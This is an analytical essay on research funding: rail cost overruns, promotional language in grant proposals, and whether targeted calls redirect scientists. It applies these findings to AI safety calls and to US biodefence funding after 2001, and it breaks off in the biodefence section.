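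Flyvbjerg later changed his emphasis. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021), he and his co-author Bester identified over-optimism as the root cause, with planners repeatedly underestimating the importance of geology, prices, schedules and complexity.

Projects can also run over budget when the estimates are honest and not optimistic overall. Suppose four lines would each cost $100 million, and engineers estimate them at $80 million, $90 million, $110 million and $120 million. The estimates are right on average. A government that builds the two lines with the lowest estimates expects to pay $170 million but ends up paying $200 million, an overrun of 18%, because it chose the lines whose costs the engineers had underestimated.

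Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that selected projects turn out worse than forecast on average whenever uncertain forecasts influence which projects go ahead, even if other considerations matter too. To estimate the size of the effect, they took 461 road and rail proposals from a Swedish national plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors and selected the 100 projects that then looked best. When the typical error was 30%, the selected projects' costs and benefits were about 15% worse than forecast. When it was 50%, they were about 30% worse. The shortfall also grew with tougher competition. With a typical error of 40% and only one proposal in ten succeeding, the simulated winners had cost errors of almost 40% and benefit errors of almost 30%. Choosing by forecast was still much better than choosing at random.

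A lopsided pattern of errors therefore does not prove dishonesty, and selection alone could produce an average overrun of 28%. Selection is a less convincing explanation for Pickrell's cities, where five of the eight lines attracted less than a third of the expected passengers, a far bigger miss than anything in the Swedish simulations. Selection also works only to the extent that forecasts drive decisions, and in Portland much worse forecasts did not reopen the decision. Some combination of selection, wishful thinking and deliberate exaggeration seems likely, in proportions that nobody has measured. Eliasson and Fosgerau themselves accept that there is substantial evidence of deception.

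The cause matters to a funder choosing a remedy. Penalties might deter liars, but a competition among honest applicants would still favor estimates that are too optimistic by chance. A tougher entry standard would not prevent this either, and it would make the average disappointment larger. Adding the same percentage to every applicant's costs gives the funder a more realistic total budget but doesn't change the ranking of the projects.

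### What happened when the federal rules changed

The US government later adopted part of what Pickrell wanted. *Optimism Bias in Ridership and Cost Forecasts* (Voulgaris, 2017) reports that the Federal Transit Administration changed its rail grant programme partly because biased forecasts had damaged the programme's credibility. Cities must now use non-federal money to cover any cost increase after the grant agreement. Since 2001, cities with large construction grants have also had to carry out before-and-after studies, which compare the finished project with its forecasts for scope, construction cost, service, operating cost and ridership.

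The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) compiles four rounds of comparisons. The last row of the table adds up the report's figures for individual projects.

| Round | Projects with cost data | Estimate used | Final cost compared with the estimate, all projects together | Average ridership as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
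| 1990 | 9 | Early, at preliminary engineering | 105% higher | 42% |
| 2003 | 21 | Late, at the grant agreement | 14% higher | 67% |
| 2007 | 21 | Late, at the grant agreement | 15% higher | 72% |
| 2020 | 29 | Late, at the grant agreement | 2% lower | 92% |
| 2020 | 29 | Early, at entry to the programme | 34% higher | – |

The improvement from a doubling of costs to a small saving is partly due to the 1990 round using early estimates and the later rounds using late ones. On early estimates, the overrun fell from 105% to 34%. That is still a big improvement, but much of the cost growth now happens before the grant agreement instead of after it. The busway between New Britain and Hartford, Connecticut, is an extreme example. Its estimate rose from $88 million when it entered preliminary engineering to $567 million in the grant agreement. It cost $546 million, so the 2020 comparison counts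 it as slightly under budget.

Pickrell had warned that a ceiling would do little if the government negotiated it after a city had already chosen its project. He wanted the ceiling tied to the forecast that officials used to make the choice. Negotiating the ceiling late also gives a city a reason to ask for a high one. In the 2020 round, 20 of the 29 projects finished at between 90% and 100% of the agreed cost. Either good management or generous allowances that cities then spent could produce that pattern.

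The ridership figures have a similar weakness. The earlier rounds used forecasts for about 20 years ahead, while the 2020 round used opening-year forecasts, which are easier to get right. When these cities applied, the agency rated projects only on the long-range forecasts, so the fairly accurate opening-year forecasts did not help them win grants. The long-range forecasts were often much higher. For Houston's Southeast line, the city forecast 17,200 daily passengers at opening and 28,700 in the long run, and a survey after opening counted 5,600.

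The Federal Transit Administration credits the gains to experience, better passenger surveys, larger reserves for surprises and closer review, as well as to the rule on overruns. All of these changed over the same decades, so the record can't show how much the rule contributed. The record does make it fairly clear that forecasts can improve when the funder keeps and checks them. In its 2007 study, the agency still said that poor documentation limited its ability to work out why major forecasts had failed.

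### Promotional language in research proposals

Research grants usually cover most of a project's direct costs, so a laboratory often pays an even smaller share than a city does. Such a large subsidy is easier to defend for AI safety research than for a streetcar, because a university team that finds a way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model gets very little of the benefit itself. But a team that pays almost nothing has little financial reason to drop a weak project, and it has to win the money with a written proposal.

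The most thorough evidence on how proposals have changed comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) examined the summaries of 901,717 projects funded from 1985 to 2020. They listed the adjectives whose frequency had changed significantly between those two years. Two of the researchers read sample sentences and marked an adjective as hype if more than 30% of its uses were promotional, meaning that deleting the word or replacing it with a neutral one would lose no information. This left 139 adjectives, of which 130 had become more common. The share of summaries containing at least one of the 139 rose from 72% to 97%. By 2020, 36% of summaries contained the word "novel".

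Their best-known figure, 1,378%, is the average increase across the 130 words that became more common, many of which were rare or absent in 1985. "Sustainable" appeared once that year and then rose by more than 25,000%. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024) wrongly describes the result as a rise of over 1,300% in the number of promotional words per million. Words used to claim importance became 50% more common and words used to claim novelty about three times as common, which is a substantial change but far less than a fourteenfold one.

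Some of this language may be harmless. Words such as "diverse", "accurate" and "international" can be plain descriptions, and under the 30% rule most uses of a listed word could be too. Some datasets really have become massive. Words also weaken with use, and Millar and colleagues suggest that "novel" may now mean little more than "new".

Funders are partly responsible. In a follow-up, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, the same team searched 16,495 of the NIH's own funding calls and found all but one of the 139 words. Their overall frequency in the calls rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. For 55 of the words, including "transformative", "scalable" and "impactful", the trend in the calls resembled the trend in the proposals. Applicants may well be repeating the language of the calls, which would be relabelling their work more than exaggerating it. The evidence for this is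 limited, because any two things that rise steadily over the same period will be correlated, and the team did not match individual calls with the proposals they attracted. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023), the team found that 133 of the words had also become more common in papers from NIH-funded research.

### Does promotional language win grants?

Most earlier work on promotional language in grant proposals had data only on funded grants, so it couldn't show whether such language helps. Two studies from 2024 also included rejected proposals. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used applications to the NIH, the NSF and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, and found that proposals with a higher percentage of promotional words were more likely to win. The other, a study of grant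 success, covered the full text of more than 11,000 funded and rejected biomedical proposals and also found that promotional wording was associated with success.

Neither result shows that the words caused the success. A confident team with a strong idea may write more boldly and also deserve the money. Peng and colleagues found some support for this reading, since promotional proposals also scored higher on estimated innovativeness and predicted citations. On that evidence, the language is at least partly a signal of real quality. But both measures are estimates, and an innovative proposal can still promise results that never arrive. In computer experiments, the researchers also found that promotional words may improve the impression a proposal makes, which suggests that wording has some influence of its own.

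If it does, a competition for research money would select optimistic pitches much as a rail programme selects low cost estimates. Even if every applicant believed what they wrote, the winners would still disappoint on average. The effect would be strongest where few applicants succeed and reviewers struggle to judge feasibility, as is often the case in new research fields.

Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed about 50 academics at one British and one Australian university about impact statements, the part of a grant application that explains how the research will benefit society. Academics admitted embellishing these statements, and some regarded them as a game they had to play to get funded. This is the best evidence here that the exaggeration is deliberate, because the applicants described their own behavior. A small sample from two universities can't show how common the practice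 is. Reviewers who expect embellishment may also discount what they read, in which case the exaggeration wastes effort without misleading many people.

### Whether earmarks make it worse

None of this research isolates the effect of earmarking. The NIH studies pool targeted and open grants, and British funders asked for impact statements even when researchers had chosen their own topics. In a 2020 call that Millar and colleagues describe as typical, NIH asked applicants how they would keep up "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research", so the pressure to promise a lot may come from a funder's standard wording as much as from an earmark. Few studies compare earmarked grants with open ones on this point, so the claim that earmarks in particular encourage researchers to overpromise is still a hypothesis.

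Earmarking could make applicants exaggerate more or less. When a funder names the problem it wants solved, an applicant who promises only modest progress may look weak beside one who promises a solution. But in an open competition, applicants have to argue for the importance of their topic as well as their method, which gives them more to exaggerate. The rail evidence suggests that competing for someone else's money is enough to inflate promises. Naming the topic may have more effect on what researchers study than on how much they promise.

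Settling the question would require a stored forecast, a measured result and a rule about when to compare them, as the rail studies eventually had. A research funder could keep each winning proposal and check, two years after the grant ended, whether the method worked on the systems the team had named, at the cost and scale it had promised. The comparison would have to use the original proposal, because research programmes often revise their milestones for good reasons. A project judged only against its latest milestones can appear to be on time when it is behind its original schedule, much as Hartford's busway appeared cheap.

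## Targeted research calls in the US and Europe: do scientists change what they study?

Funders issue targeted calls to draw researchers towards subjects they would otherwise neglect. Evaluators can test whether this works by using a computer to compare scientists' papers from before and after a grant. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH records to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction, and concluded that even small changes are expensive. Later studies of British, Swedish, Norwegian and Swiss grants have produced conflicting results on whether targeted money changes researchers' direction more than other money does.

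### How the NIH chooses a topic

Most NIH grants go to scientists who propose their own topics, but the agency also runs targeted calls. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied calls in which the agency set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million per call for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

NIH staff told Myers that the topics come from two sources, described in the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*. Some come from Congress, whose yearly spending bills regularly contain "soft earmarks", or requests for research on a particular disease. Others come from the staff, who look for "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. The staff usually combine the two. For example, after the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for work on Zika, and the agency included a Zika vaccine in a wider call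 for defences against a long list of bacteria and viruses.

### Measuring the distance between a scientist and a call

Myers needed a number for how far each scientist would have to move to answer each call. He compared the call's stated objectives with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that the PubMed database of medical literature uses to find related articles. The algorithm gives every topic in a document a weight, and then adds up the overlap between two documents:

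- weight of topic *j* in document *x* = λ × √(1/*f*)
- similarity of documents *a* and *b* = the sum, over all topics, of (weight in *a* × weight in *b*)

Here λ rises with how often the document uses the topic, and *f* is how common the topic is across all documents. Both weights contain √(1/*f*), so their product contains 1/*f*. A shared topic that occurs in one document in 10,000 therefore counts 100 times as much as an equally prominent one found in one in 100. Two papers about the same rare virus are probably related, while two that both mention cells may not be.

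Myers expresses distances in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. One standard deviation is not a dramatic change. For example, he takes a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and places three projects at the average distance from that work and one standard deviation either side: a dengue vaccine trial in the same kind of monkey, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Myers remarks that virologists who develop vaccines tend to keep doing so.

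### The price of moving

Scientists have to weigh the money a call offers against the trouble of applying and of changing their laboratory's work. Myers studied this tradeoff by looking at who applied, since he could not observe the scientists' reasoning. He matched about 140,000 scientists with the calls they might have entered, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and found that the scientist applied in about one of every 1,800. He then estimated how the chance of applying depended on how similar the scientist's work was to the call, how much money was available, and how many rivals the scientist could expect.

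Rivals matter because a call with more money attracts more applicants, and the added competition makes it less attractive to each of them. If Myers had ignored this, he would have underestimated scientists' interest in money. Nobody records how many competitors a scientist expects, so he predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money, then added up the predictions for each call to estimate the expected competition. Accounting for competition in this way raised the estimated effect of money by nearly three-quarters in one version of the model.

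In the same version, a scientist's chance of applying was 17.5 in 10,000 higher if their research was one standard deviation closer to the call's topic, but only 4.1 in 10,000 higher if the call offered one standard deviation more money. A call would need more than four standard deviations of extra money to make up for one standard deviation of extra distance. The effect of similarity is also concentrated among scientists already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

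The ratio of the two effects gives the price of changing what a scientist studies. In the best-known version, moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This estimate comes from the abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018). In an article for general readers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers wrote that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change, a common size of change in the data. In his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), he puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more money produces a change of about 1%. These figures agree. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 30% change requires 300% more money, or four times the original sum. If an extra $1 million a year is a fourfold increase, the starting grant must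 be about $330,000 a year, not far from the $400,000 or so that winners in Myers's data received in their first year.

The $4 million estimate covers more than retraining and new equipment. In Myers's model, distance from a scientist's current work can raise the cost of applying and also lower the expected award, since reviewers may prefer an applicant with a record in the subject, and the estimate combines both effects. No one has tested an award this large, because $4 million is more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. The estimate may also be too high if staff aim calls at gaps that scientists find unappealing, because some of the reluctance Myers measured may then be dislike of the topic. Congressional requests may bias it in the opposite direction, because lobbying tends to favour diseases where the science is promising.

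Still, changing topics plausibly takes a lot of money and time, since a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 and a specialist's knowledge takes years to build. The pattern also appears outside medicine. Gautheron (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that the effort of learning new material affected how they shifted their work between topics. Myers finds it surprising that almost no major funder pays for the change itself. He knows of no grant meant to let a laboratory change its focus, since funders nearly always expect papers in return.

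### What winning a targeted grant changed

The decision to apply shows what scientists say they are willing to do. To measure the effect of the money, Myers had to compare funded applicants with unfunded ones, who may have had worse ideas. He dealt with this problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. Panels organised by area of science score the proposals, but institutes organised mostly by disease pay for them, and each institute's budget runs out at a different score. Two proposals can therefore receive the same score when only one went to an institute with enough money to fund it. The difference in what the two scientists publish afterwards is a fair measure of the grant's effect.

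In a study of 4,949 applications to targeted calls, Myers found that winners published more than equally rated losers and wrote papers closer to the call's objectives. Dinerstein (2019) puts the increase in publications at 16% to 24% in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of the early draft of Myers's paper. The grants therefore changed what people studied, at least among those who had chosen to apply.

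The change may not last. Myers wrote in his 2019 article that both effects fade after four to five years, about when the money would run out, since Dinerstein describes the grants as typically lasting four years. But in the 2024 slides, the answer to whether the redirections are persistent is a plain "yes". The two statements may differ only in what "persistent" means, as the yearly estimates in Myers's appendix stop five years after the award. A funder hoping to create a lasting field would be safer assuming that the effects fade.

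### Whether the extra cost is worth paying

If scientists dislike changing topics, a funder has to offer them more to do it. Targeted awards in Myers's data were about 8% larger over their lifetime than open awards in the same area of science, and about 12% larger when he compared awards to the same scientist. Myers also reports in his slides that applicants had better odds in targeted competitions, although in the sample he used to study publications, the raw success rate was slightly lower in targeted competitions (47%) than in open ones (50%).

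Myers nonetheless concluded that the extra cost "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue these grants. The raw averages show a similar pattern. Before applying, scientists in both targeted and open competitions had published about 17 papers on average as first or last author. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published an average of 10.3 and applicants to open competitions 9.0. Winning either kind of grant raised the standing of the journals scientists published in by the same amount, roughly 7%.

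This verdict is more favourable than that of the 2018 draft, which described the costs and benefits of the two kinds of grant as "quite similar", so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. It is also based on the number of papers and where they appeared. A government issues a call because it thinks a paper on the neglected topic is worth more than a paper on another one, and neither measure tests that belief. The finding does challenge the suspicion that targeted calls mainly attract weak researchers who can't win money in open competition.

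### Three European comparisons

Researchers can use a large grant to start something new even when the funder hasn't set the topic. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, therefore compared British researchers who won thematic grants with similar researchers who won open (responsive-mode) grants, covering 10,475 recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They used citation links to sort each person's papers into topics and measured how much the mix of topics changed during and after the grant. Recipients of thematic grants changed direction slightly more. Both groups moved back towards their original interests when the grants ended, and the study found no evidence that thematic grants had made recipients' research more diverse.

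When scientists drift back to their old subjects after the funding ends, the call has failed only if the funder wanted more than the work it paid for. A ministry that needs three years of research on a crop disease can be satisfied even if the plant scientists then return to their earlier work. Their return matters more to a government that hopes to build a community of researchers who will still be working on the problem a decade later.

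In their working paper *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), Mancuso and Broström studied scientists who had applied unsuccessfully for targeted research grants in Sweden. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave them the names of all applicants to 21 targeted calls between 2011 and 2018. For each call, they also found comparable scientists in the same fields who had not applied. They measured how closely each scientist's publications matched the text of the call before and after it was issued, and compared the changes.

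Suppose that the similarity of non-applicants' research to a call rises from 20 to 22 because the whole field is moving that way, while the similarity for both funded and unfunded applicants rises from 30 to 36. Applicants have moved four points more than non-applicants, but the funding has added nothing, because the unfunded applicants moved just as far without it.

In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) found that applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, with no significant difference between winners and losers. The number of papers each group published did not explain the result. This does not prove that there was no difference between winners and losers, but in the working paper Mancuso and Broström described the result as contrary to their expectation that winners would shift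 further.

The third study, *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, comes from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in London. It covers grants from the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation, and addresses much the same question as the British study. It found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes in researchers' topics than open grants did. Topics shifted gradually under both. RoRI adds that "targeted funding" covers programmes with very different aims, and that publications would not show some of the effects a programme might be meant to have, such as patents or work with public bodies.

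*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a 2025 conference abstract by Brady, Traag and colleagues, appears to be an earlier and more positive description of the same project. The team planned to use more than 10,000 targeted and 80,000 open grants, including some from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Their initial results suggested "a close alignment" between what researchers published and what the targeted funding was for. This alignment doesn't show that the funding changed what researchers studied, since someone who already worked on malaria could win a malaria grant and keep publishing on malaria.

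| Study | Groups compared | Did targeted money change direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Myers, United States | Winners and equally rated losers of targeted calls | Yes, for about four to five years |
| Madsen and Nielsen, Britain | Winners of thematic and responsive-mode grants | Slightly more than open grants did, until the grant ended |
| Mancuso and Broström, Sweden | Winners, losers and non-applicants | Applicants moved, but winners no further than losers |
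| RoRI, Norway and Switzerland | Winners of targeted and open grants | No clear difference from open grants |

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the scientists who apply are already close to the topic. Myers's figures on who enters are strong evidence of this, and Forskningspolitikk's *how project funding contributes to science society communication*, a commentary on research policy, describes thematic calls as a way for investigators who are "already interested" to tailor their work. If applicants are already close to the topic, even a call that works perfectly will change what they study only slightly.

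Selection could also explain the Swedish result, even if the calls didn't change what anyone studied. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with people whose past work was similar, but matching can't account for people's plans. A chemist who decided in January to start working on batteries will apply to a battery call in March and publish on batteries whether or not the application succeeds, so it will look as if the call prompted the change.

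Mancuso and Broström prefer to explain the change by an "application effect". Writing a bid makes people read about the subject, think of new experiments and find collaborators, and those who lose may carry on with other money or with a cheaper version of the project. They cite a study by Ayoubi and colleagues of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research, in which applicants went on to publish more than comparable scientists who had not applied, whether or not they won. If this explanation is right, a targeted call redirects even the applicants it doesn't fund, whereas if selection is right, it redirects nobody. Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the two explanations. A funder could do so by drawing up twice as many worthy topics as it can afford, choosing at random which ones to announce, and following the researchers closest to each.

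The application effect would also partly reconcile Myers's result with the Swedish one. Myers compares winners with losers, which removes anything both groups gained by applying and leaves only the effect of the money. But the results still conflict on that effect, which was positive in the American data and undetectable in the Swedish data.

Grant size may account for some of this. The awards in Myers's sample averaged about $1.9 million over their lifetime, and an American laboratory that does not win that much may have to give up the project. A smaller grant that pays for one project among several would not change most of a researcher's publications, and an unsuccessful applicant could replace it more easily. None of the four studies tested this explanation by comparing how large and small awards affected what winners went on to study.

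Relabelling is harder to rule out. Myers and the Swedish team both measured direction through the words in scientists' papers. Grant winners have a reason to use the funder's vocabulary only while the grant lasts, so relabelling would look like a change of direction that fades. The British study is less exposed to this problem because it sorted papers by their citations, and moving into a different literature takes more effort than adding a fashionable phrase to an abstract. It also found a small shift, so relabelling probably doesn't fully explain the results.

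RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' publications as a whole shifted much less. This looks very much like the fungible money in the earlier example of the research group with the £300,000 interpretability grant. Suppose a scientist writes ten papers during a grant, including four on the funder's topic that they would have written anyway. If those four acknowledge the targeted grant and the other six acknowledge other sources, the grant will look completely successful in the funder's records, even though the scientist hasn't changed what they study. An evaluator who collects only the papers that acknowledge the grant will therefore almost always find that it worked.

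### Project descriptions move further than publications

If researchers adjust their proposals more than their work, comparing the two directly should reveal a gap. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 26,510 health projects funded by the European Union and the NIH. The EU's collaborative programmes use strategic calls, and over the years officials had pushed them towards research with more direct use for patients and health services. The comparison programmes mostly let scientists choose what to study. They include the European Research Council, which funds research on scientific merit alone.

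The team sorted projects into five levels: basic biomedical research, treatments, diagnosis and screening, risk factors in the population, and health management and policy. They classified 50 projects by hand, then used these to begin training a program to classify the rest from their titles and abstracts. They also examined the papers the projects produced.

Descriptions of the EU's collaborative health projects moved sharply away from basic biology between the 2008–2014 and 2015–2021 programmes. More than a third of the later projects fell under management and policy, and only a small share under basic research, according to *Navigating the Future of Health Research* (2026), the team's own summary. Descriptions of European Research Council projects and most NIH projects changed much less. Publications from the EU's collaborative projects moved in the same direction, but more moderately,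 and basic biomedical research remained a central part of them.

Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues see this as good news. In their summary they say the changes are "not merely rhetorical" and argue that applied programmes still produce basic knowledge, so strategic funding has not displaced it. The data are also consistent with a less generous reading, that scientists learned to describe laboratory work as health policy. The difference between descriptions and papers could also have a more ordinary cause. Each project has one description but may produce many papers, and if the biologists in a consortium publish more than the policy specialists, the papers will look more biological than the project was. Papers also report separate steps towards the aim stated in the proposal. Even so, anyone who judged the EU's policy by its project descriptions would have overestimated how far the research had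 moved, and applicants have the most reason to use promotional language in those descriptions.

### What researchers lose when they change topic

Researchers who switch topics leave behind experience that is associated with highly cited work. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, distinguishes specialisation in a topic from experience of it, which people often confuse. A professor with 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other subjects is less specialised than a young researcher whose five papers are all on heart transplants, but has far more experience of the topic. Alnor scored the teams behind nearly a million biomedical papers on both measures and checked which papers were among the most cited 5%. Both measures were associated with being in that group, but the association was markedly stronger for experience.

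These are correlations, and citations are an imperfect measure of value, because an experienced team is also a well-known one. But the distinction is useful to a funder, because a team that moves to a new subject starts with little experience of it. Its early papers may have less influence, and a grant that ends after a year or two may pay for the least productive part of the change. However, Alnor measures the experience of the whole team, so a newcomer can add experience by working with someone who already knows the subject. Targeted calls may encourage this. A French study by Carayol and Lanoë, which Mancuso and Broström describe, found that winners of thematic grants broadened their range of co-authors more than winners of open grants did, although research from the open grants was cited more.

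Evidence on whether changing topic harms researchers is mixed. In the work Alnor reviews, Hill and colleagues found that researchers who switch topics receive fewer citations, while Yu and colleagues found that physicists who made larger changes over their careers gained more. Two other studies suggest that researchers do best by concentrating on one or two subjects at a time and changing them over the years. Timing may also matter. Generalist mathematicians did better than those who specialised in one area until the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematics became available abroad, after which the specialists did better. Teodoridis and colleagues concluded that specialists have the advantage when a field is changing quickly.

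### What to expect from an AI safety call

If AI researchers behave like the scientists in these studies, a targeted safety call will mostly attract people who already work close to its topic, and counting the papers that acknowledge it will overstate its effect. Proposals will match the call more closely than the resulting papers do. Some rejected applicants will move towards the topic anyway, and many funded researchers will move away again when the money ends.

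DARPA's AI Forge awards pay up to about $1.5 million for one year, nearly four times what the average winner in Myers's data received in the first year. By his estimates, that yearly rate would be almost enough to shift a biomedical scientist's research topic by one standard deviation. But the total is smaller than an average NIH award, and a laboratory is unlikely to reorganise itself for a year's income. It is more likely to assign the work to people who can start immediately, which again means people who already do something similar.

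AI researchers would probably need less money than biologists to change topics, though there seems to be no comparable estimate for them. Many safety experiments require only rented computing power and a model that anyone can download. The literature on most safety topics is only a few years old, so a newcomer has less to catch up on. Someone who trains models can apply much of the same skill to testing or interpreting them. If the cost of switching is low, a modest grant could redirect a lot of work, and Myers's $4 million would be far too high for this field.

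Some agendas will be harder to move into than others. Formal verification requires mathematical training that most machine learning researchers don't have, and some questions about the most capable models require access that only their developers can give. A call that covers both interpretability and formal verification may therefore draw newcomers into interpretability while funding established specialists in formal verification. Researchers who could earn a company salary will also want more funding than they need to change topic.

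If researchers could move into AI safety easily, they would also find it easier to leave. A biologist who has bought equipment and spent two years learning to use it has a reason to stay after the grant ends, but a machine learning researcher who moved to AI control in a month can move on to the next call just as quickly. Relabelling is also easier in a young field, because what counts as part of the field is less settled. Researchers can present work on making models more reliable as safety research by writing a new introduction.

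The effect of a targeted call is also hard to measure because the field changes quickly. Interpretability grew rapidly between 2020 and 2025 with little earmarked money, so researchers who won an interpretability grant in those years would probably have published more on the subject even without it. Comparing their work before and after the grant would therefore overstate the call's effect. Rejected applicants are the obvious comparison group, and funders already have their names.

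## US biodefence research after 2001: did earmarked money displace other work?

Studies of targeted calls mostly follow the scientists who apply, so they reveal little about the subjects those scientists leave. In 2005, after the US government had increased spending on biodefence research almost fortyfold in four years, American microbiologists complained that the new money was drawing resources away from the rest of their field. The agency in charge denied this. Both sides published figures that can be used to test parts of each claim.

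### The money and the priority list

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015). The Bush administration and Congress responded by funding research on vaccines, drugs and tests against biological weapons. The NIH's share went to its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). According to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), the institute's biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.16 billion in 2003 and $1.66 billion in 2005, nearly 40% of its total spending that year. Congress added $371 million for buildings in 2003.

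Expert panels helped NIAID decide which microbes the money should cover. Category A covered the most serious threats, including smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. Categories B and C covered agents that would be harder to use as weapons or less likely to cause widespread harm. The full list had more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and common causes of food poisoning such as *Salmonella*.

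NIAID reserved part of the money for targeted calls and convened its own panels to judge the proposals. Scientists could also propose their own biodefence projects, which the NIH's ordinary review panels judged alongside other microbiology proposals.

### The microbiologists' count

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised an open letter to the NIH's director, which *Science* published in March 2005. Its 758 signatories had received NIH grants for research on bacteria and fungi or had served on the committees that awarded them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. They argued that research on a few potential biological weapons was taking money from subjects that mattered more to public health. Six of them worked at UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, which gave tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant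 pneumonia as examples of such subjects (UCSF, 2005).

The signatories compared grants awarded in 1996–2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. NIAID objected that the second period was eight months shorter, which makes any fall look larger. The last column of the table corrects for this by comparing yearly averages.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
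|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Harmless "model" microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

The objection was fair, but it removes less than half of either fall.

NIAID also objected that the signatories had searched a public database of grant summaries for disease names. More summaries mentioned plague than described research on the bacterium that causes it. Some applicants were presumably adding a fashionable disease to their proposals, so part of the fifteenfold rise may be relabelling. But relabelling can't be the main explanation, because NIAID's own count of biodefence grants rose from 82 in 2000 to an expected 887 in 2005.

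The third and most serious objection was that the signatories' data came from four review panels, while 21 panels had reviewed the bacterial physiology grants that NIAID awarded in 2000 and 30 had reviewed those it awarded in 2004. When NIAID counted awards from every panel, it found that bacterial physiology awards had risen sharply in 2003, when the big increase in biodefence funding began. But the additional panels probably handled some of the new biodefence proposals, so the total could have risen even if awards for ordinary bacteriology fell.

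### Whether the money was additional

NIAID's main defence was that the government had already decided to spend the money on biodefence. If the NIH had not received it, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have, and either might have given less to university microbiologists. The claim is plausible because the money was a direct response to the attacks, but nobody can check what Congress would otherwise have done.

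The budget figures mostly support NIAID. Its non-biodefence spending grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, compared with 50% across the NIH. If NIAID had taken money from its other programmes to fund biodefence, their spending should have grown more slowly than the NIH's. This comparison would not detect displacement across the whole NIH, which could have happened if Congress gave the NIH smaller increases because biodefence money already made its budget look generous. Growth in the NIH's non-biodefence spending did slow from 9.7% in 2003 to 1.8% in 2005, but the end of a planned doubling of the NIH budget would have slowed it anyway.

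NIAID's spending on non-biodefence project grants rose by 40% over the five years, but the number of grants rose by less than 4%, from 3,168 to 3,280, and was falling by the end. NIAID blamed rising costs over the life of each grant. The average grant grew by 35% in value, so a microbiologist could face stiffer competition for a grant even though the subject's budget had grown.

### What counted as biodefence

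NIAID acknowledged that it had reclassified some work. Before 2003, its general microbiology budget had paid for studies of anthrax and plague. The biodefence budget then took over many of these studies, which freed general funds for grants on other microbes. This is the same substitution as in the example of the £300,000 interpretability grant, except that the funder made it. The reclassification suggests that some biodefence money helped the rest of microbiology. NIAID did not say how much, but it had classed only $42 million of its spending as biodefence in 2001, so the amount was probably small compared with the new budget.

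The priority list was broad, which makes the dispute harder to settle. NIAID reported that between 2000 and 2004 its funding for outside research rose by 105% on tuberculosis, 270% on *Salmonella* and 560% on *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. Biodefence money paid for part of these increases. The signatories had named all three infections as important to public health, so the figures seriously weaken their claim that biodefence had deprived such diseases of funding. The figures don't bear on the complaint about model microbes, which no one would list as potential weapons.

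A broad list can also make research appear displaced when it wasn't. If NIAID moves a *Salmonella* grant from its general budget to its biodefence budget, the number of non-biodefence grants falls by one, although the same scientist is still doing the same experiments. A fair count would apply the same definition of biodefence to every year and classify grants by the work they paid for.

### Applicants or reviewers?

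The NIH's director met the protesters in May 2005. For that meeting, the NIH prepared slides titled *NIH Extramural Support in Bacteriology Research* (NIH, 2005), which reported applications and awards for the two groups of panels the signatories had studied. The figures include special panels, which the NIH convenes for particular batches of proposals. The table combines the two groups.

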